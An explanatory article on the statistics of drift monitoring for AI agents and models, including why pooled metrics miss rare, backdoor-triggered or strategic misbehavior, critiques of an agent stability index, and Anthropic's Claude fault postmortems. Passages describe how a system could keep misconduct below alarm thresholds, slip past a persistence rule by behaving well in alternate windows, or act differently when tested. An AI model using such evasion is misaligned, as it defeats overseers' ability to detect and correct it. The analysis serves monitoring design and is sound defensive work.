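# Why aggregate drift statistics miss rare, triggered or strategic changes in behavior

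## What a drift monitor measures and how it can fail

A drift monitor compares a summary of a system's recent behavior with a summary of its earlier behavior and raises an alarm when the gap is larger than chance would explain. The summary pools many records into one number, so a change in a very small share of them moves the number by less than its ordinary fluctuation and does not set off the alarm. For the same reason, the monitor misses behavior that occurs only after an uncommon cue, as well as a system that limits its misconduct to stay below the alarm threshold. Some changes do not show up in the records at all, so a larger sample would not reveal them.

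### Windows, statistics and thresholds

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's inputs, outputs or actions. Banks monitor it because they learn slowly whether their models work. A scorecard, the model that estimates an applicant's chance of default, may predict that 5 of 100 new customers will default within twelve months, and the bank must wait a year to check. In the meantime, the bank compares its current customers with those whose data it used to build the scorecard, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents in finance, which are language models that call tools and take actions.

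A drift monitor compares two sets of records. The reference window holds earlier records, ideally from a period when the system behaved acceptably. The rolling window holds a fixed number of the most recent records, such as the last 10,000, and the monitor recomputes its statistic as new records replace old ones. The reference window may stay fixed, grow, or slide behind the rolling one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides the work of a typical detector into four stages: choose the windows, condense each into a description such as a histogram, measure how much the descriptions differ, and put that difference on a common scale, usually with a statistical test.

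Shorter windows let a drift monitor react faster but make its numbers less steady. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that the drift a detector reports is also partly a product of where the windows fall. For instance, if a mean rises at a steady rate, comparing the first half of the period with the second shows only half of the total rise. A state that produces few samples before the system leaves it may be undetectable even in principle.

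An aggregate statistic reduces the windows to one number. The simplest is a difference of means, such as the average reply length, tool-call count or refusal rate in the rolling window minus the average in the reference window. These are surface statistics, which are computed from visible output rather than the model's internals. The t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error. The experiments in *STUDD* (2021), a method for detecting drift without labeled data, include both the t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is sensitive to a distribution's shape as well as its center. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of records at or below each value $x$ in the two windows, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

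The population stability index, or PSI, is the usual choice in credit scoring and works on categories. If category $j$ holds a share $p_j$ of the reference window and $q_j$ of the rolling window, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_j (p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, suits data such as text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text), where no single quantity is the obvious one to average. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in expectation between two distributions over a whole class of functions:

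$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}f-\mathbb{E}_{Q}f\big).$$

The class depends on a kernel $k$, which measures the similarity between two records. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the squared MMD from samples: add the average similarity between different records in the first window to the same average for the second, then subtract twice the average similarity between records in the first window and records in the second.

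The last part of a drift monitor is the threshold for raising a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are flags raised when nothing has changed, but makes the monitor miss more real changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj first choose what share of windows from an unchanged agent may raise a flag, between 1% and 10% depending on the agent's risk tier, and then derive the threshold from that share. At 5%, a monitor that tests a fresh window every hour raises more than one false alarm a day on average. At 0.1%, it raises about one every six weeks, but needs over twice as many records to catch the same change equally often.

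Users of the PSI commonly take a value under 0.10 to mean little change and a value of 0.25 or more to mean they should act. Ba (2026) objects in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs correspond to no particular false alarm rate. When nothing has changed, the quantity $\frac{nm}{n+m}\mathrm{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of records in the two windows and $r$ is the number of categories. With five categories and 100 records per window, an unchanged system would therefore exceed 0.10 in about 29% of comparisons, but with 1,000 records per window it would do so in fewer than one in a billion.

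Ba advises calculating a drift test's power before drawing any conclusion from the absence of an alarm. Power is the chance that the test would have detected the smallest change worth detecting. If it is below 80%, the absence of an alarm is not evidence that behavior stayed the same.

### Rare, triggered and strategic changes

Rare behavior occurs in a very small share of records, and no one is hiding it. For example, if a drug side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,500 patients has an 86% chance of including no one who experiences it. Cases appear as more people take the drug.

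A triggered change in behavior appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. In a language model, such a change can come from a backdoor, a rule planted or trained into the model. A tester who does not know the trigger may never produce it, and so may see only normal behavior even after trying many ordinary inputs.

A change is strategic when its size or timing responds to the monitor. A cashier who knows that the manager investigates any shortfall above five dollars can take four dollars a day. Narayanan and Nagaraj concede that an adversary who knew their monitor's baseline could craft inputs that steer an agent into harmful behavior while keeping the drift score under the threshold.

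Rare, triggered and strategic changes overlap, since a trigger that arrives once in a million requests also produces rare behavior. They differ in what controls the share of affected records. For a rare fault, ordinary use determines that share. For a backdoor, it depends on whoever can supply the trigger. For a strategic change, an adversary sets it while taking the monitor into account.

### Why a small share disappears in the average

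Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the records moves from the old distribution $P$ to a new one $Q$ while the rest stay as they were. The rolling window then follows the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

If a quantity has mean $\mu_P$ under $P$ and $\mu_Q$ under $Q$, the dilution formula gives its mean in the window as $\mu_P+\varepsilon(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$. However drastic the new behavior is, it shifts the average by only $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two means.

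The noise does not shrink along with $\varepsilon$. It shrinks only with the number of records: with $n$ in each window and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two window means has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a one-sided test with false alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$, the shift has to be at least $z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors, where $z$ denotes a quantile of the normal distribution. Solving for $n$ gives

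$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}.$$

The number of records needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so detecting half the share takes four times as many records. Kaplan (2026) reaches the same rule in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which describes a test that asks a model a fixed set of questions before and after a change. The smallest drift the test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors (for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power), and halving that minimum takes four times as many questions. The sample-size tables in *How many to sample?*, a guide for monitoring animal welfare, show nearly the same ratio. When the true rate of bad outcomes is 1%, lowering the 95% upper limit from 1.10% to 1.05% raises the number of observations needed from 29,799 to 113,244.

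Changing the statistic does not by itself remove the need for a sample size on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between $P$ and the mixture is exactly $\varepsilon$ times the gap between $P$ and $Q$, and the same holds for MMD, because both are differences of expectations. The PSI shrinks faster, roughly as $\varepsilon^2$ when the affected categories were already common, but its noise falls as $1/n$, so the required sample size still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

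Suppose a filter flags 2% of an agent's records, and a new fault that it always catches appears in about one record in 10,000. The flag rate rises by 0.01 percentage points to 2.01%. In a window of 10,000 records, the fault adds one flag to an expected 200, a count with a standard deviation of about 14. To detect the rise with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the monitor needs about 34 million records in each window. A longer rolling window cannot make up for a short reference, a limit that Ba derives for divergences such as the PSI. For the flag rate, this means that with fewer than about 17 million reference records, the monitor cannot reach 90% power however much new data it collects. A fixed PSI cut-off is even less sensitive. The PSI for this change is about 0.0000005, and the flag rate would have to climb from 2% to about 8.6% to reach a cut-off of 0.10.

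Searching for one instance is a much smaller task, provided that an instance is unmistakable. The chance that $n$ records contain none is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to 5% at about $n=3/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one instance requires about 30,000 records. Conversely, if $n$ records contain no instance, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ at confidence $1-\alpha$.

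| Rise in flag rate, from 2% | Records per window to detect the rise | Records for a 95% chance of one marked instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 4,200 | 300 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 340,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | about 34 million | 30,000 |

The 30,000 figure assumes that every instance is "unmistakable", meaning it has a mark that ordinary records never have, and that someone or something checks every record for that mark. The 34 million figure is so much larger mostly because the filter also flags 2% of ordinary records. If a better filter flagged only one ordinary record in 10,000, the same fault would double the flag rate, and about 260,000 records per window would be enough to detect it. Improving the filter can therefore help more than collecting data for years.

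Large samples also create a problem, because a test that can detect a rise of 0.01 percentage points will detect harmless rises of that size too, and a new group of customers could easily cause one. du Pisanie and colleagues question the use of significance tests in credit scoring for this reason, since samples there are often so large.

An adversary can use the same formula to calculate how many flagged actions it can add with little extra risk of an alarm. For example, if the monitor compares two windows of 10,000 records at the 5% significance level, a system that adds five flagged actions to each rolling window raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 8%. Sequential detectors, which add up evidence from one window to the next, make this evasion harder to sustain but do not rule it out.

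### Three causes of failure

In all the examples so far, the monitor fails because it has too little data. The change is in the records and shifts the statistic, but the shift is too small to distinguish from noise. More records would help, and so would a less noisy flag.

A monitor can also fail because it computes the wrong statistic, one that changes little or not at all even though the records contain the difference. du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift at once, one toward higher risk and one toward lower, leaving the average predicted default rate unchanged. Kaplan found a similar problem in a preliminary run that scored a model on seven dimensions of alignment. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the model's score for declining unneeded resources and power fell by about 18 percentage points, but its overall score did not change. The run was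 small, and the interval on that drop ran from about 7 to 30 points, but a larger run with new questions confirmed a fall of 12 points. In drug safety, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that an average effect over all patients can mask differences between groups.

A drift monitor can also miss changes in how features correlate. An agent might open confidential files in 10% of its sessions and email outside addresses in 10%, at first never in the same session and later always in the same one. Both rates stay at 10%, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature separately misses the change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) points out this limitation and also proves that some changes cancel out between the two windows whatever distance the detector computes.

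The PSI is undefined when a category is empty in one window, as it would be before a new behavior first appears, because the formula then requires the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. Ba reports that practitioners get around this by setting the undefined term to zero or by merging categories until none is empty. Either fix can erase the evidence of a new behavior. Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, a related measure that stays finite when a category is empty.

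Splitting the traffic into slices and testing each one often helps, but it makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A team can compensate by tightening each test to the 0.25% level. If the whole fault falls in one of twenty equal slices, the affected share within that slice is twenty times larger than in the pooled traffic, and the team needs only about a tenth of the total traffic that the pooled test required. This gain depends on choosing slices that isolate the fault, which is hard when nobody knows the trigger.

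Finally, a monitor can miss a change because nothing it records is different. If the records have the same distribution before and after the change, every test raises an alarm equally often in both periods, at any sample size. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an agent that continues to approve 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons, which a new kind of input could exploit. They propose also recording and monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. A monitor also misses a backdoor whose trigger never comes up during testing, because none of the test records are affected.

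Kaplan produced something close to this in the laboratory by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave the aligned answer to questions about its own resources and power 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice alone. That gap was within the noise, but the measurement could have missed a drop of about 3 points, so it does not rule out a small difference. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points, and readings of the model's internal activations had also moved. Kaplan found the large gap by turning reasoning off, since asking more questions with it on could at best have measured the small gap more precisely. There may be no such setting to change for a model that behaves differently whenever a question looks like a test, and Kaplan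 accepts that such a model can defeat any behavioral measurement.

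## A stability score for AI agents, averaged over fifty interactions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures of AI agents' records, such as replies, tool calls and messages to other agents, into one score called the Agent Stability Index. The index covers systems in which several language-model agents share a task. For example, a router might send database queries to one agent and compliance checks to another.

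### Twelve measures in one number

Rath sorts the measures into four groups and rescales each to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Weight | Measures | Weight of each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of replies to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.10 |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tool calls; parameter values | 0.083 |
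| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Share of decisions that reach agreement; messages per handoff; how far each agent keeps to its own kind of task | 0.083 |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in reply length; new types of error; share of interactions that need a human override | 0.067 |

The monitor compares replies by turning each one into an embedding and taking the cosine of the angle between embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. It compares the order of tool calls using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If an agent used to search, read and send but now only searches and sends, the distance is one. The override measure is a proportion.

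The index is the weighted sum

$$\mathrm{ASI}=0.30\,\bar C+0.25\,\bar T+0.25\,\bar I+0.20\,\bar B,$$

where each term is the average of one group's three measures, in the order of the table. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor then computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

### Slow, broad decline

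Rath designed the index to detect gradual degradation. In the paper's opening example, a router begins to favor some agents over others, queries shift toward common but unsuitable phrasings, and handoffs become redundant. Each change is small, but together they lower performance by 10% or more.

A combined score suits this problem. If twelve measures have equal weights and independent noise of the same size, a drop shared by all of them stands out about 3.5 times ($\sqrt{12}$) more clearly in the average than in any single measure. A drop in only one measure stands out about 3.5 times less clearly in the average than in that measure itself. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) describes the same trade-off in monitoring many data streams at once. Summing the streams' detection statistics works better when many streams are abnormal, while watching the largest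 statistic works better when only a few are.

All the evidence for the index comes from simulation. Rath modeled 847 workflows in enterprise automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents meant to behave like GPT-4 and Claude 3-series models. The index fell below 0.85, a milder threshold than the alarm level of 0.75, after a median of 73 interactions. In a separate experiment, the index for untreated control workflows fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions. At a steady pace, it would have crossed 0.75 after about 140.

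The speed of the fall depends on the behavior Rath built into the simulation, so the result shows that the index can register a broad decline, but not that real agents decline this fast. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), which presents another agent monitor, repeats the 73-interaction figure without new measurement. There is some evidence that real models drift gradually. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organizations drifted from their usual helpful-assistant manner in long coding sessions, though the size of the change depended on which judge scored it.

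### One act among fifty interactions

If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person in one of every 1,000 interactions, at random, the chance that a window of 50 contains at least one such email is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%. About 95% of windows would therefore contain none. Real rates can be far lower. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that tens of millions of monitored runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents produced no incident of the highest severity in real conversations.

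When a window does contain the email, the dilution formula applies with a share of one in 50. A reply with no resemblance to the baseline lowers the average similarity of replies by at most 0.02 and, after weighting, the index by at most 0.002. If each measure were a simple average over the window, the index would fall only from 0.94 to about 0.92 even if the interaction scored zero on all twelve measures, and eleven of the 50 interactions would have to score that low to bring the index below 0.75.

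Comparing an agent with its own baseline also won't expose one that has sent such emails at the same rate since its first day, because that agent has not drifted. Twenty interactions are a small sample as well, so a behavior that occurs in 10% of interactions has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### The collapse of a single measure

The index can also miss a change that affects every interaction if the change shows up in only a few measures. No measure carries more than 0.10 of the score, so if the index starts at 0.94, any one measure can fall to zero and the index will still be at least 0.84, too high to trigger the alarm. If every measure starts at 0.94, the whole behavioral boundaries group can fall to zero and the index will be 0.752, just above the alarm level. People could be overriding the agent at every interaction, with new kinds of error throughout, without triggering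 the alarm. A breakdown that bad would probably lower other measures too, but the alarm would then depend on those side effects.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, describes how a high score on one dimension offsets a low one on another in a weighted average. In the stability index, a fall of 0.3 in the override measure lowers the index by 0.02, and a rise in the similarity of replies from 0.75 to 0.95 cancels it. For indices that need to limit this offsetting, the handbook suggests a geometric mean, which multiplies the measures instead of adding them. With Rath's weights and a start of 0.94 on every measure, a geometric index would fall below 0.75 once any response-consistency measure fell below about 0.10. It would still miss the misdirected email, because one interaction in 50 cannot move an averaged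 measure that far.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also score agents on twelve metrics in four groups, but they keep safety out of the overall average. They argue that averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. This agent would still get 0.99 on their separate safety score, which is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of a violation. They therefore treat any deterioration in safety, however small, as the breach of a hard constraint.

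Other designs don't combine their measures into a single number. *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures how an agent's stored memories change its actions, keeps its dimensions separate and avoids manual weights. A team could also give each of Rath's measures its own alarm, which amounts to monitoring the largest deviation. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) describes this approach as the best when a change affects few streams. Each alarm then needs a stricter threshold, as do separate tests on slices of traffic.

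### Three windows in a row

The index raises an alarm only after staying below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. This rule reduces false alarms, since a window of 50 interactions is noisy and one low reading may mean nothing, but it also filters out isolated events. Suppose one misdirected email were enough to push the index below 0.75. If the windows do not overlap, all three would have to contain a misdirected email to raise an alarm, and the probability of that is $0.0488^3$, or about one in 8,600.

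Rath does not specify how far the window moves between readings, and the effect of the alarm rule depends on it. If the window moves one interaction at a time, a single email stays in 50 successive windows, so the rule filters out very little. If it moves 50 at a time, three windows take 150 interactions. The median simulated workflow had only 127, so the alarm could never have sounded in at least half of the workflows.

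Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, advises against persistence rules, which trigger an alert only after a metric has stayed bad for a set time. The timer restarts whenever the metric recovers, even for a moment. In one example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and an alert that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never fires. The wait is also the same however severe the problem is, so under a one-hour rule, a total outage triggers the alert no sooner than a 0.2% error rate does.

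With non-overlapping windows, an agent that misbehaved for two windows and behaved well in the third would escape Rath's rule in the same way. The paper does not test the index against an agent that tries to evade it, and lists adversarial drift detection as future work.

Google recommends setting an allowance for errors and alerting on how fast the service uses it up, measured over several window lengths at once. For example, a team might send an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its monthly allowance in one hour or 5% in six hours. Severe failures then trigger an alert sooner than milder ones. Something similar could work for agents, provided someone or something recognizes and counts each bad act.

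### Error clusters and human overrides

The index tracks new types of error and human overrides, and both can help with such recognition. Error clustering groups the agent's errors by type, so a new type can form its own group even when the total number of errors hardly changes. But the act has to register as an error and recur often enough to form a group. An email to the wrong person may not register, because it usually returns the same success message as an email to the right one.

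Overrides are informative when the problem happens often and people notice it. In Rath's simulation, drifted workflows needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 in stable ones, and a rise of that size would clearly lower the override measure. A single override in a window of 50 lowers the index by only about 0.0013. Since a person has already caught the act in that case, a report of it is more useful than the small change in the average.

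People also miss many harmful acts when most of what they review is routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, a coding agent. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and that the share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the misdirected emails, an override would appear in about 0.7% of windows. Reviewer fatigue could raise the index, assuming it counts fewer overrides as greater stability.

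### Judging each run separately

A monitor can evaluate each trajectory, the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task, instead of averaging over interactions. The monitor in *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It uses transition rates from earlier runs to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes when that chance is too high. It can therefore flag an agent that has read a confidential file and is about to send an email, even if each step looks harmless alone.

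On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), with an average of 3.7 steps of warning, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step without memory of the earlier ones caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor receives the task category as an input, and its detection rate may reflect little else. Every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging runs. The test set kept these proportions, so a rule that flagged all communication and data-handling runs and no others would also have caught about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 34 safe runs. The runs took place in a sandbox, and the labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what its emails contained.

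Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, provides cleaner evidence by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a language model that saw only the request and the reply could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

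Monitoring during a run can also stop a bad step before it happens. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, use fixed rules to detect when a coding agent is about to make a mistake, such as submitting a patch without testing it. Their system blocks the step and advises the agent on what to do next. Across several models and two benchmarks, it raised the share of software issues that agents resolved by an average of about 10 percentage points.

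Rare violations still take a lot of work to find, even when each run is judged separately. If one run in 1,000 contained a violation, a monitor with the error rates that Dhodapkar and Pishori report would raise about 124 false alarms for every violation it caught. The step-by-step judge that Mohammadi tested might do far better, but its record of no false alarms in 100 clean runs is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 36 false alarms per violation even if it caught every violation.

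## Faults in Claude that reached only some requests

In 2025 and again in 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, gave some users worse answers for weeks before the company found the causes. The faults were ordinary engineering mistakes that nobody was hiding. Most of them reached only part of the traffic or did modest damage, and Anthropic's evaluations (the tests it runs on its models) largely missed them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure bugs from August and September of that year, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to Claude Code.

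| Fault | Began | Fixed | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | up to 18 days |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
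| Limit on reply length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days |

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, which are words or parts of words. A routing bug sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to those servers, which made the answers worse. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour of August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

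The misrouting affected some platforms and users more than others. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18%, while on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one misrouted message, and some were affected much more severely. The fix of September 4 did not reach all of Bedrock until September 18.

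The corrupted tokens came from a configuration mistake on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization there occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others received code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks from the most probable ones. To find those quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make errors only among improbable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 had accidentally masked the bug, and engineers exposed it when they removed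 the patch, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic tested each change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before release, and sent it to a small group first. The company says these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix the code, and a benchmark that checks only the finished program will record a success.

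Even without any recovery, the average would have shown little of the routing bug. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouting lowered a request's chance of success from 70% to 50% (Anthropic has published no such figure). By the dilution formula, a 20-point loss in 0.8% of traffic lowers the average by 0.16 points. The last column below gives the number of graded requests needed in each window to detect the drop 90% of the time with a one-sided 5% test.

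| Requests in the window | Share misrouted | Fall in success rate | Graded requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 1.4 million |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | about 3,600 |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 0.036 points | about 28 million |
| Misrouted requests only | 100% | 20 points | about 100 |

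Benchmarks contain far fewer than 1.4 million tasks, and although live traffic is large enough, nobody has graded it. An evaluation that bypasses the production router would also miss the bug at any sample size, because none of its requests would be misrouted. Anthropic's plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems addresses this, and the company gives the routing error as an example of what such evaluations should catch.

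Other problems also slowed the search for the causes. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, and better tools for investigating user reports. It replaced the approximate method with a slightly less efficient exact one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The character check is probably the best suited to its purpose, because Thai script hardly ever belongs in an answer to an English question, so a single instance is worth investigating.

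A similar check could have worked for the compiler bug, since engineers can compute the exact list of most probable tokens and compare it with the approximate one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who complained that the published test for this bug only printed its output and that Anthropic was responding with more evaluations. Hearn wanted unit tests, which run code automatically and fail if the result is wrong. His criticism is fair for a component with a known right answer, though a unit test would still have to cover the batch sizes and model configurations that triggered the bug.

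### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the loss acceptable and announced the change inside the product. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

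The reasoning was discarded because of a bug in a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. The model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also forced the servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

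A benchmark that runs each task straight through would never trigger this bug, because no session sits idle for an hour. The code had also passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, some of whom used builds for testing new features rather than the public version. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

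Automated code review also caught the bug when Anthropic later ran it on the faulty changes. With the related code repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic introduced the limit on reply length with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The limit was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

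This loss was missed because it was small. Dilution does not explain the miss, since the instruction went into Claude Code's prompt for every task. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a comparison of two independent runs of 500 tasks each would detect the fall only about 27% of the time, and 90% power would take about 4,100 tasks per run. Comparing the two prompts task by task takes fewer tasks, about 940 for the same power if one task in ten changes its outcome.

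Anthropic's account doesn't give the size of the evaluation or its margin of error. A company that runs many evaluations should expect one to drop by chance occasionally, although a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely here. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, gradually release changes that might lower intelligence, and move more of its staff to the public build.

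### Monitoring each slice of traffic

According to Anthropic, the 2026 changes looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Testing slices separately, such as by platform, session age or request type, keeps unaffected requests from diluting the signal. In the routing example, comparing 100 misrouted requests with 100 correctly routed ones would usually reveal the 20-point loss. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, finding 100 of them would take about 12,500 requests, whereas the pooled test needs 1.4 million in each window.

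Whether the discarded-reasoning fault affected a session depended on the session's longest pause. Suppose 5% of sessions had paused for over an hour and their success rate fell by 20 percentage points. The overall success rate would fall by one point, which takes about 36,000 graded sessions per window to detect. Among paused sessions alone, 100 per window would be enough, and a sample of 2,000 sessions would include about that many. The fair comparison is with paused sessions from before March 26, since sessions that people leave and return to probably involve longer and harder work than the rest.

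A team does not know in advance which attribute matters. Three platforms, four models, four ranges of session age and five types of request make 240 combinations. The table below assumes 240,000 graded requests in each window, spread evenly over the combinations, and a normal success rate of 70%.

| Test | Requests per test | Smallest fall detected nine times in ten | Expected false alarms per round |
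|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic together, at the 5% level | 240,000 | about 0.4 points | 0.05 |
| Each slice, at the 5% level | 1,000 | about 6 points | 12 |
| Each slice, at a stricter level to limit false alarms | 1,000 | about 10 points | 0.05 |

A 20-point loss confined to one combination would lower the overall average by only 0.08 points, too little for the pooled test to detect, but the stricter slice test would detect it easily. A team needs to run both tests, because the slice tests would miss a one-point loss across all traffic that the pooled test would detect. Real traffic is split much less evenly across combinations than this example assumes, and some combinations may have only a few dozen requests in a window.

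Slicing by one attribute at a time leaves 16 larger groups, but it would miss the 20-point loss in this example. Even in the most favorable grouping, by request type, the affected combination makes up one forty-eighth of its group and lowers the group's average by about 0.4 points. After correcting for 16 tests, the monitor could reliably detect only a fall of about 1.2 points or more in that group.

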